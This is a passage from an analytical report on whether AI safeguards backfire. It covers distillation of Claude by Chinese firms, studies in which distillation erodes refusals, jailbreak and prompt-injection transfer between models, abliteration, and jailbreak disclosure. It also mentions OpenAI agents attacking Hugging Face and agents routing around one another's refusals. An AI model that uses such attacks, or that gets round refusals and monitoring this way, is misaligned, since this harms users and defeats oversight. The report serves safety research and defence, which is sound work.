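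In September, Anthropic published a longer account accusing seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported in February. It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot, but these mostly involved Anthropic's Opus models, so they don't confirm what Kratsios said about Fable.

Moonshot had also been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presenting the answers as Kimi's. This complicates the usual account of displacement, because some people who chose Kimi over Claude were using Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic could see what they asked. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person.

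American security agencies made similar accusations that month against DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The four companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports the commerce ministry's reply that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but it objects to the fraudulent accounts and the secrecy, which the ministry's reply doesn't address.

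### Whether the copied models lack safeguards

The evidence that these companies collected Claude's answers is fairly good, although most of it comes from the private records of Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular companies through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, notes that in February OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns against their models.

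There is much less evidence about the safety of the resulting models. In February, Anthropic wrote that copied models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it said the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no test of the companies' models to support either statement. It says that, in its own research, distilled models could help with dangerous tasks in biology and hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. Just Security writes more cautiously that safeguards "do not necessarily transfer", and adds that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a campaign has produced.

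If a test found weak safeguards in Kimi or DeepSeek, the cause might be that the companies spend little on safety training, rather than distillation. To find out, someone would have to compare the same model trained with and without Claude's answers, and probably only the companies could do that. Academic researchers have made this kind of comparison, but only with much smaller models. DeepSeek V4-Pro also showed some restraint, occasionally refusing when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on hacking.

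### Safety data that made models easier to jailbreak

In principle, distillation could spread safety too. A developer that can't afford much safety training could train its model on a safer model's refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested this in several languages, because models are often easier to jailbreak in languages other than English.

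The researchers used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They gave it about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages from the XSafety dataset, then fine-tuned three small open-weight models on its responses. They tested these student models on 3,150 harmful prompts from another ten-language dataset, MultiJail, which includes Swahili and Javanese, two languages that were not in the training data. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human raters on a sample of 300.

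The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of the test prompts. In the main run, all three students gave more unsafe answers after training on the teacher's responses than before.

| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all of o1-mini's responses | After training on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
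| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but the small rise for Llama could easily be due to chance. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became easier to jailbreak, by 0.85 to 8.43 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases things a model learned earlier, here including its original refusals. All three students became worse at school maths problems too, which fits this explanation. The students may also have exaggerated their teacher's occasional mistakes, turning o1-mini's few unsafe answers into a larger weakness.

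They also suspect what they call "boundary" responses. o1-mini often gave a careful, partly helpful answer instead of a one-sentence refusal, for example about a controversial historical event or in an unsafe roleplay. A small model might learn from such answers to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop. An automated judge put about a third of o1-mini's responses in this category.

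When Zhang and colleagues left out the boundary responses and trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started. Gemma still got worse, but by less than half as much. Maths scores fell by similar amounts in both experiments, which suggests that general forgetting was not the main reason Llama and Qwen had lost their refusals. The boundary responses seem a better explanation for those two models, but something else must also have affected Gemma. No experiment separately tested whether the students exaggerated o1-mini's mistakes.

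### Harmless data and compromised teachers

A student can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests when its training data have nothing to do with safety. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used a standard set of everyday instructions to distill larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones from the same families. The students already had refusal training. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, attacks against the Llama student succeeded 12 percent of the time before distillation and 40 percent afterwards.

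How much safety a student lost depended on whether its training text included the special markers that normally show a chat model where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. On another test, SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student's rate of unsafe compliance rose from 16 to 51 percent with the markers, but only to 19 percent without them. The student also improved less at following ordinary instructions when the markers were left out.

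Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the format of the student's training text matters most. Their results for Llama and Gemma support this less clearly, because the largest losses occurred when both the teacher and the student used the markers, and there was little damage when only one did.

The teacher may not be essential to this effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, without a teacher, raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53 percent, slightly more than distillation did. On HarmBench, however, distillation did more damage to Llama than ordinary fine-tuning did. So at least some of the apparent danger of distillation comes from fine-tuning in general.

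A teacher model affects its student more when someone has weakened the teacher's refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals to varying degrees in a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 billion parameters. They had these teachers answer 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained ordinary copies of the same models on the answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 of 100 harmful test prompts and its student to 60, compared with 6 for a student trained on the unaltered Qwen model's answers. By the researchers' measure, 61 percent of the teacher's weakness had passed to the student.

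The Llama student took longer to become unsafe. It gave only 5 unsafe answers when its teacher gave 45, but 33 when its teacher gave 97. Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning, because a trait passes through data that seem unrelated to it. Checking the training prompts for dangerous requests would not reveal the problem.

Earlier research suggests that the effect may not occur between models with different origins, so these results are weak evidence about a Chinese model trained on Claude. They are more relevant to someone who uses an uncensored model to train another from the same family. The students of the unaltered models stayed almost as safe as their teachers, which also gives developers a reason to protect models that will be used as teachers.

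### A successful transfer of safety

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) got a better result by copying much less. Its teacher was a copy of the student, altered to refuse everything. The student wrote its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training pushed it to match the teacher's use of only the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusing. The aim was to preserve everything else the student had learned.

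Across seven safety tests, the method lowered the average success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 4.59 to 1.48 percent and hardly changed the model's general ability. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell only from 3.75 to 3.54 percent. One of the methods that Li and colleagues used for comparison, which trained on equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data, raised Llama-3-8B's rate to 15.76 percent, so safety training can evidently go wrong without an outside teacher as well.

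SafeSteer needs access to the inner workings of both teacher and student, so a company that can only collect Claude's answers couldn't use it to copy Claude's restraint. The students that Zhang and colleagues trained on simple refusals are more relevant to that company, because the training used only text from another company's model. Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell by about half. A developer can therefore copy some of a teacher's restraint, at least with small models, if it chooses the examples carefully.

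### How much of this a safeguard causes

Whether a teacher model's safeguard has backfired depends on how its students compare with those it would have produced without the safeguard. Claude would presumably have taught DeepSeek's models to program just as well if it never refused requests, so their gain in programming ability isn't a case of backfire. The same reasoning applies to the finding in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can make an open model more capable of harmful tasks.

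Copying still reduces how much good the safeguard does, because it raises hB, the average harm from an attempt that moves to another model. In the earlier worked example, a safeguard prevented 2.6 units of harm after subtracting the harm from displaced attempts and from refused harmless requests. Suppose distillation made the alternative model twice as harmful per attempt, raising hB from 0.004 to 0.008. The displaced attempts would then cause 4.8 units of harm instead of 2.4, and the safeguard would prevent a net 0.2 units, which is almost no benefit but not a backfire.

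The loss of refusals that Budathoki and colleagues found in student models isn't backfire either, because nobody was trying to make those models safer. In König and colleagues' experiment, the problem was a teacher model with suppressed safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is different because training on safety data, which was supposed to make Gemma and Qwen safer, made them easier to jailbreak. This was a failure of the students' own safety training and doesn't show that o1-mini's safeguards made anything worse. Without those safeguards, o1-mini would have answered many of the same prompts harmfully, and students trained on those answers would probably have been far less safe. The extra harm may also be tiny in practice, because a model with 2 billion parameters has little knowledge that would help a serious attacker.

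A teacher's developer might still have to choose between two safeguards that affect students differently. Careful, partly helpful answers are better than curt refusals for many of the teacher's own users. But if other developers collect those answers and train on them without sorting them, their models may become less safe than if the teacher had refused. Zhang and colleagues' results make this plausible, but no one has shown that it happens outside the laboratory. Refusals and careful answers might make up only a small part of the data that developers collect in practice.

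### Defences against distillation and what they cost

Anthropic looks for signs of distillation in its traffic, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and bans the accounts responsible. Resellers quickly replace banned accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. As with verification for security professionals, legitimate customers may be unable to pass.

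Other defences make the answers less useful as training data. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so honest users also see less of how it reached an answer. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't alter the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. This presumably inconveniences some developers whose software edits earlier messages for ordinary reasons.

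Altering a model's answers seems to do little to stop a weaker model learning from them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences by training a 7-billion-parameter student on 10,000 answers from a larger model of the same family. Paraphrasing the answers had almost no effect. Putting deliberate mistakes into 30 percent of them lowered the student's score for conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but barely affected its maths or programming. A company that used this defence on everyone would give its customers wrong answers nearly a third of the time.

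The only defence that seriously weakened the student was removing the reasoning and leaving just the final answers. This cut the student's maths score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but didn't affect its programming. However, the teacher's maths score, measured on the answers a customer would receive, also fell, from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. Removing the reasoning shouldn't make a correct answer wrong, so the procedure probably lost or garbled many of the answers. A commercial service could surely do this better, but its customers would still lose the explanations.

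The student in Jiang's test was already a capable model, so it may have scored well at programming because of what it knew beforehand. Jiang also assumed a copier who asks each question once and doesn't check the answers, and a more careful one would probably do better. The test measured the student's abilities but not its refusals, so the results don't show whether these defences make copied models safer.

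Newer methods try to spare ordinary users. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines the goal as lowering the student's accuracy by more than a large threshold, δ, and the teacher's by no more than a small one, ε. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the model's writing style only when the system detects suspicious queries, while keeping the answers correct. A wrongly suspected customer would get a slightly unnatural answer, which is much better than a refusal. But this defence works only if the system can recognise a copier, which must be difficult when a company like Moonshot forwards questions from real customers.

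Safeguards on one model may also lead developers to copy another. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking problems and Opus mainly to grade its answers. If this account is right, it is clearer evidence of displacement than most ordinary misuse cases because it includes the reason for the switch. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Fable's safeguards may still have limited what GLM-5.3 learned if the replacement was a worse teacher, but Anthropic doesn't report how much GLM-5.3 learned from it.

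## Jailbreaks and safety research that spread from one model to others

Jailbreaks can pass between models too. Jailbreak transfer, in which a jailbreak found on one model also works on another, is the basis of an argument that strong safeguards can backfire. The argument has four steps:

1. A well-defended model attracts more effort from people who want to break it.
2. This effort produces stronger jailbreaks than anyone would need for a weaker model.
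3. The jailbreaks become public.
4. People use them on less protected models, which then do more harm than they would have done otherwise.

The extra harm would count towards E, the indirect effects, in the formula for a safeguard's effect. There is some evidence for the first three steps but very little for the fourth.

### From the best-defended models to the rest

Developers themselves fund some of the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. A developer would have little reason to offer that much for a model as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5.

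Criminals also have reason to attack leading models because these models are more useful, even after a jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much ability models lost under 28 jailbreaks. On average, a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking still beat an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. The most capable models are often the best defended, so it is hard to tell how much of the effort to attack them is due to their defences.

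*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that provides the best evidence for the second step. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that someone else's AI agent will read. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

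Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of the 44 that broke Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 percent worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, though 25 to 64 percent worked on more vulnerable models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier and larger competition, reports the same pattern.

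These results show that attacks that work on robust models are stronger, but not that the robustness led anyone to invent them. Weak attacks may have failed on Opus, leaving only the strong ones. Contestants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't set out to beat the one with the best reputation. They also reused attacks that had worked on one model against others, which may have made transfer look more common than it is.

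The third step depends on what people do with a jailbreak once they have it. Some publish it at once, as a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did with one for Claude Fable 5 in June. But participants in OpenAI's bounty program have to keep theirs secret.

The fourth step is the weakest because a strong attack adds little danger to a model that simple attacks already break. In the rerun, 53 percent of all the attacks broke Qwen3 VL, and most of the attacks came from less robust models. Strong attacks add more danger to moderately robust models. Only 16 percent of the whole collection broke Gemini 3 Pro, but presumably at least 44 percent of the attacks that had broken Opus did. There seems to be no documented case of a jailbreak developed for a well-defended model causing real harm through another.

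The argument is also more convincing for prompt injection than for ordinary jailbreaks. Someone who wants help with a scam can pick the weakest model available, so they don't need the strongest jailbreak. The victim of a prompt injection has already chosen a model, perhaps a fairly safe one, and a transferable attack could make it unsafe.

### Why the same jailbreak works on different models

In 2023, Zou and co-authors drew attention to jailbreaks that transfer between models. They used a computer search to find jailbreaks for two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that these jailbreaks succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85 percent on GPT-3.5. An attacker could therefore develop jailbreaks on a downloaded model and then use them on a hosted one.

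Jailbreaks developed on one model now work less well against models from the best-defended companies. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and tried them on many others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the most resistant, followed by Google's, and several open-weight models were the least resistant. The attacks succeeded about 44 percent of the time on five other sizes of Qwen 2.5 and 35 percent on four Llama 3 models. The difference suggests that related models share weaknesses, but the smallest Llama was more vulnerable than most of the Qwen models, so model family doesn't fully explain which models are vulnerable.

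Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked inside the models for the cause of jailbreak transfer. A language model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation. They counted two models as similar if harmless prompts with similar representations in one model tended to have similar representations in the other. They then tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, with ten answers to each.

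A jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it worked strongly on the first model and when the two models were similar. No very similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models might also have had similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They trained three "student" models on "teacher" models' answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In the largest pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked better on its teacher, even though nobody had asked the teacher a harmful question. The companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude could in principle use their copies to develop jailbreaks for Claude. But the experiment used fairly small models without classifiers,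 which Angell and colleagues recommend as a defense because they are separate from the model.

Student models trained from the same teacher may also share weaknesses with each other. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weaknesses by counting how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. If one attack breaks them all, the group has a "vulnerability monoculture", like a field of genetically identical crops.

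| Group | Attacks needed before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Some of this decline could have come from fine-tuning weakening each model, as it did in the distillation experiments described earlier. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared this weakening with the loss of diversity in a third group, made up of ten small models. The models' individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3 percent, while the number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent. The loss of diversity therefore seems real, at least for attackers who have the models' weights, as the researchers did.

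### When shared weaknesses matter

Safeguards can also fail together because they use the same method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains why this matters when a developer relies on several layers of protection. Suppose each of ten layers fails against 10 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, only one attack in ten billion gets past all ten. If they are perfectly correlated, one in ten does, the same as with a single layer. The paper concludes that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the other layers.

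If the ten safeguards instead belong to ten competing models, a malicious user needs only one model to comply. If the models fail independently, he has about a 65 percent chance of finding one that does. If they all fail on the same requests, his chance is only 10 percent, because the other nine will refuse whatever the first one refuses. He therefore benefits when companies' models have different weaknesses.

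Shared weaknesses are more dangerous when an attacker wants to reach many victims at once. A single malicious web page could compromise agents from every company, and users would have no safer model to switch to. If several companies bought the same filter, anyone who learned to bypass it could attack all their customers.

Similarity between models may also help defenders. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) studies whether defences carry over between models that behave alike. The draft-model paper that reports Zou's results considers screening prompts with a small, cheap model. If jailbreaks for a large model also work on the small one, a host could try each prompt on the small model first and check whether the output is harmful.

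### Image classifiers that armed attackers

The most direct evidence that defending one model can endanger others comes from image recognition. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) examines classifiers, programs that label photographs. An attacker can fool a classifier by slightly altering a photograph's pixels, and adversarial training, which trains the classifier on such altered images, makes it harder to fool. Awad and colleagues used ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers to build attacks, then tried those attacks on other classifiers whose inner workings the attacker could not see.

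The table shows how often the targets still labelled the images correctly, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Attack built on | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary classifier | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| A hardened classifier | 26.6% | 13.2% |

An ordinary classifier loses about six percentage points if attackers get hold of someone else's hardened one, so the defence causes new harm to another model. Hardened classifiers resisted attacks built on ordinary ones fairly well, but did worst against attacks built on other hardened classifiers. Awad and colleagues suggest that hardening teaches classifiers to rely on similar features, which gives them a common weakness.

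It's unclear how far this applies to language models. Changing pixels is very different from rewording a request, and the attacker needs full access to the hardened model. Nobody outside Anthropic has that access to Claude. Publishing the weights of a thoroughly hardened language model would come closer to the conditions in the experiment.

### Old jailbreaks on newer models

A jailbreak may stop working on the model it was written for but still work on others. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that tests models for weaknesses, runs its collection of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

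The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. Hall doesn't say how large the collection is or how much harm the 11 jailbreaks made possible. 0DIN also benefits from the idea that every new model needs testing, although a smaller fall than the one from 130 to 11 would have been better for selling tests. The fall is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

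So known techniques became much less effective against Claude as Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. The counts don't cover models from developers who did less. Those models may still be vulnerable to most of the collection, and a new model with only basic refusal training could be exposed to all of it at release. But that would be true even if Anthropic had never improved its own safeguards. The 11 techniques that still worked on Claude matter more for the backfire argument because, if the competition results are a guide, they are the most likely to work on other companies' models too.

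### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make a more general claim. The better developers align a model with their own values, the easier they may make it for someone else to reverse those values. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. A model can't behave well without some way of telling good behaviour from bad.
2. Better alignment sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned.
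3. A sharp, separate distinction is easier to reverse without damaging the model's other abilities.

The first premise is plausible, but it applies to almost any capable model. A model trained on much of the internet has learned what a scam is, whether or not anyone has also trained it to refuse to write one.

The third premise has good evidence in open-weight models. Angell and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Arditi and co-authors that refusal in several such models depends on a single direction in their internal representations. Removing this direction stops the model from refusing, and strengthening it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. But to test the second premise, researchers would have to compare better and worse aligned versions of the same model to see which is easier to reverse.

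Even if all three premises are true, alignment backfires only if reversing it produces a more harmful model than one that was never aligned. An attacker who only removes the refusals ends up with roughly the model he would have had if the developer had never added them. The main experimental evidence for a backfire is *Emulated Disalignment* (2024), which found that combining an aligned open-weight model with its unaligned original could produce more harmful text than the original alone. This finding has little bearing on current hosted models, because their developers generally keep the unaligned versions private.

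West and Aydin argue that the paradox also applies to jailbreaks, which need no access to a model's weights. They cite theoretical work showing that if any tendency to misbehave remains, a long enough prompt can amplify it. On their view, reducing that tendency further also makes the model better at distinguishing bad behaviour from good, which a jailbreak can exploit. Recent evidence from hosted models suggests otherwise, since Claude has become much harder to jailbreak as Anthropic has worked on it. Some of the improvement comes from classifiers outside the model, so it doesn't disprove the claim about training, but it does suggest that developers can stop the paradox from mattering much in practice.

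In a third version of the paradox, the attacker leaves the aligned model unchanged and trains a second model, a "value editor", to rewrite its answers. West and Aydin found that ChatGPT refused to rewrite a sentence so that it justified Russia's attack on Ukraine, but would remove the justification from a sentence that had one. An attacker could collect many such pairs of sentences and train an editor to reverse the change. An authoritarian government could then offer its citizens a foreign chatbot with the politics altered. By forwarding customers' requests to Claude, Moonshot showed that a company can pass off another model's answers as its own, though Anthropic didn't accuse it of editing them in this way.

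This version is the hardest for the original developer to prevent, but better alignment probably makes little difference to it, because the attacker mainly wants the hosted model's knowledge and fluency and could use an uncensored model to write the pairs instead.

Alignment might also increase misuse in a simpler way, by making AI better at doing what its user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse of future, generally intelligent AI, though alignment need not do so in principle. They worry about an AI that obeys a malicious person. This is a reason to add safeguards against misuse, and they recommend making AI more robust.

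### Publishing research on refusals

Hobbyists turned Arditi and co-authors' discovery into a technique called "abliteration" for making uncensored models, and Hugging Face now hosts thousands of them. Developers also learned from the discovery how fragile refusal training can be. Before publishing a model's weights, they can use the same method to check how easily someone could strip its refusals.

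Publishing the discovery probably made uncensored models easier to produce, but people could already remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning. Without the publication, many developers would likely have trusted refusals too much. If so, keeping the discovery secret would have hurt defenders more than attackers.

Attackers can use a specific jailbreak as soon as it is published. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker and wait for a fix before they publish. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, points out that this is harder when one flaw affects several companies' models. The person who found it may have to contact each company separately, and the first company to publish a fix could alert attackers to a weakness that the others still have.

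Waiting also helps hosted models more than open-weight ones, whose downloaded copies may never get the fix. This matters mainly for prompt injections, since someone misusing their own copy doesn't need a jailbreak. A hospital that runs an old copy of an open-weight model could stay vulnerable for years after an attack becomes public.

Gray Swan, the company that ran the two competitions, decided which attacks to release from the second based on whether they transferred between models. It published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. This gives researchers real examples without giving attackers ones that work on the main hosted services, though people who use Qwen still face some risk.

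### Who learns about a new jailbreak

Private reporting can keep a jailbreak from attackers, but it can also keep it from other developers who need to fix the same flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) admitted only vetted testers. To win the full $25,000, a tester had to find one prompt that got answers to all five biology questions without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt and finding, so any warning to another company whose model had the same weakness would have to come from OpenAI, not the testers.

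Anthropic now accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many companies. The company has also promised to tell the American government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. What happened in June shows why a reliable channel is useful. When the government ordered restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak behind the order. Hall blamed the jailbreak Pliny had published, but Anthropic later traced the order to the report by Amazon's researchers.

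Gray Swan shared its data more widely. It gave the full set of attacks to the British and American government institutes that test AI, but gave each participating company only the attacks on that company's own models and on open-weight models. Google would therefore not have received the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, even though those attacks were the most likely to work on Gemini.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could fill this gap. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, which they may use only for safety and security. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. If a weaker developer uses these to fix its models, the effort put into attacking a strong model makes the weaker developer's models safer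 too, and E becomes negative. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members as of May: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests, or DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make many of the leading open-weight models. Members can also have poorly defended models. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's second competition, and 51 percent of attacks succeeded against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier in the rerun, though both companies may have trained these models before the sharing had much effect.

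The Forum plans to try sharing the collection with other frontier AI companies. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leaked collection would be most useful against developers who had never seen it.

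## How other developers respond to one developer's safeguards

Companies react to each other's safeguards even when no user, jailbreak or training data passes between their models. A business that builds on a well-behaved model may not add its own protections, and a careful developer may relax its safeguards because a rival has. Safeguards can also spread when rivals copy them or laws require them. All these reactions are part of E, the term for indirect effects in the formula for total harm.

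### Builders who trust the model too much

Many companies build products on a model that someone else trained. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox*, developers at these companies see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code and take this as permission to skip important security controls.

The essay compares the model to a bank teller who follows every rule while unknowingly helping a customer commit fraud. The teller can't see the wider scheme, but the bank can still catch the fraud because its systems flag unusual transactions and amounts over a limit. Relying only on the model's good behaviour would be like switching those systems off and hoping that well-trained tellers stop every fraud. The problem gets worse when several AI agents work together, because one may refuse to open sensitive data while another, given an innocent-sounding task, provides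 a way round the refusal.

Such misplaced trust increases harm only if the new safeguard is weaker than the protection it replaces. Suppose an app's own filter stops 80 of every 100 harmful requests, so 20 get through. The model's developer then adds refusal training that stops 60 of every 100. If the app keeps its filter and the two safeguards fail independently, 8 requests get through. If the app's developer removes the filter, 40 get through, twice as many as at the start. If the refusal training had stopped 90 instead, removing the filter would have let 10 through, and the app would still be safer than before.

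If developers rely on a model's safeguards instead of their own, their systems could easily become less safe when the two protect against different things. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends strict limits on which data an agent can reach, separate agents for separate jobs, and monitoring of the information that passes between them. A model's refusals can't replace these measures, because an agent with access to every customer's records is dangerous if someone tricks it, even if it reliably refuses to write malware.

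The essay gives no evidence that developers skip controls because they believe the model is already safe. A good test would be to have two groups of programmers build the same application on the same model, tell only one group that the model had passed demanding safety tests, and compare the protections they added. There seems to be no such study of companies that build on language models.

The closest documented case may involve only one developer, OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI may have trusted the isolated test environment to contain anything the monitors missed, but it doesn't give that as the reason. Even if it was the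 reason, OpenAI would have trusted its own safeguard too much, rather than another developer's.

Even if builders trust models too much, that is a poor reason to weaken refusals. The developer could instead tell its customers which attacks the refusals don't stop. The bank comparison supports this, since banks run fraud alarms and also train their tellers.

### Leaving safety to another company

A company may also do less because it knows that another company will have to make up the difference. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari study this possibility with game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their model has a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose AI model, and one or more "specialists", which adapt it for particular uses. The game has four steps:

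1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, the specialist's product, or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much to invest in safety.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.

Either company can pull out, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the finished product's safety, and the cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount added:

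generalist's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the generalist's model and β₁ the safety of the finished product. The revenue from each unit of safety is r, and δ is the generalist's share of it. The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company.

Suppose, for example, that r is 2, both cost constants are 1, and the companies always split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost more than it brings in. Each stops at 0.5 units, so the finished product has a safety of 1.0.

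Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.8 from the specialist alone, which is below the product's existing level of 1.0. The generalist can invest nothing in safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.8, which the specialist will do because it still makes a small profit. The generalist loses some revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work, so its profit rises. The product's safety falls to 0.8.

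| Minimum safety required | Generalist's model | Finished product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the specialist | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 from the specialist | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the generalist, 1.2 from the specialist | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, the rule on the specialist backfires only if the minimum is between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the generalist would lose too much revenue by withdrawing its investment, so nothing changes. Above 1.0, the product has to be safer than it would have been without regulation, but the generalist still leaves most of the work to the specialist. At 1.2, that work uses up all of the specialist's profit.

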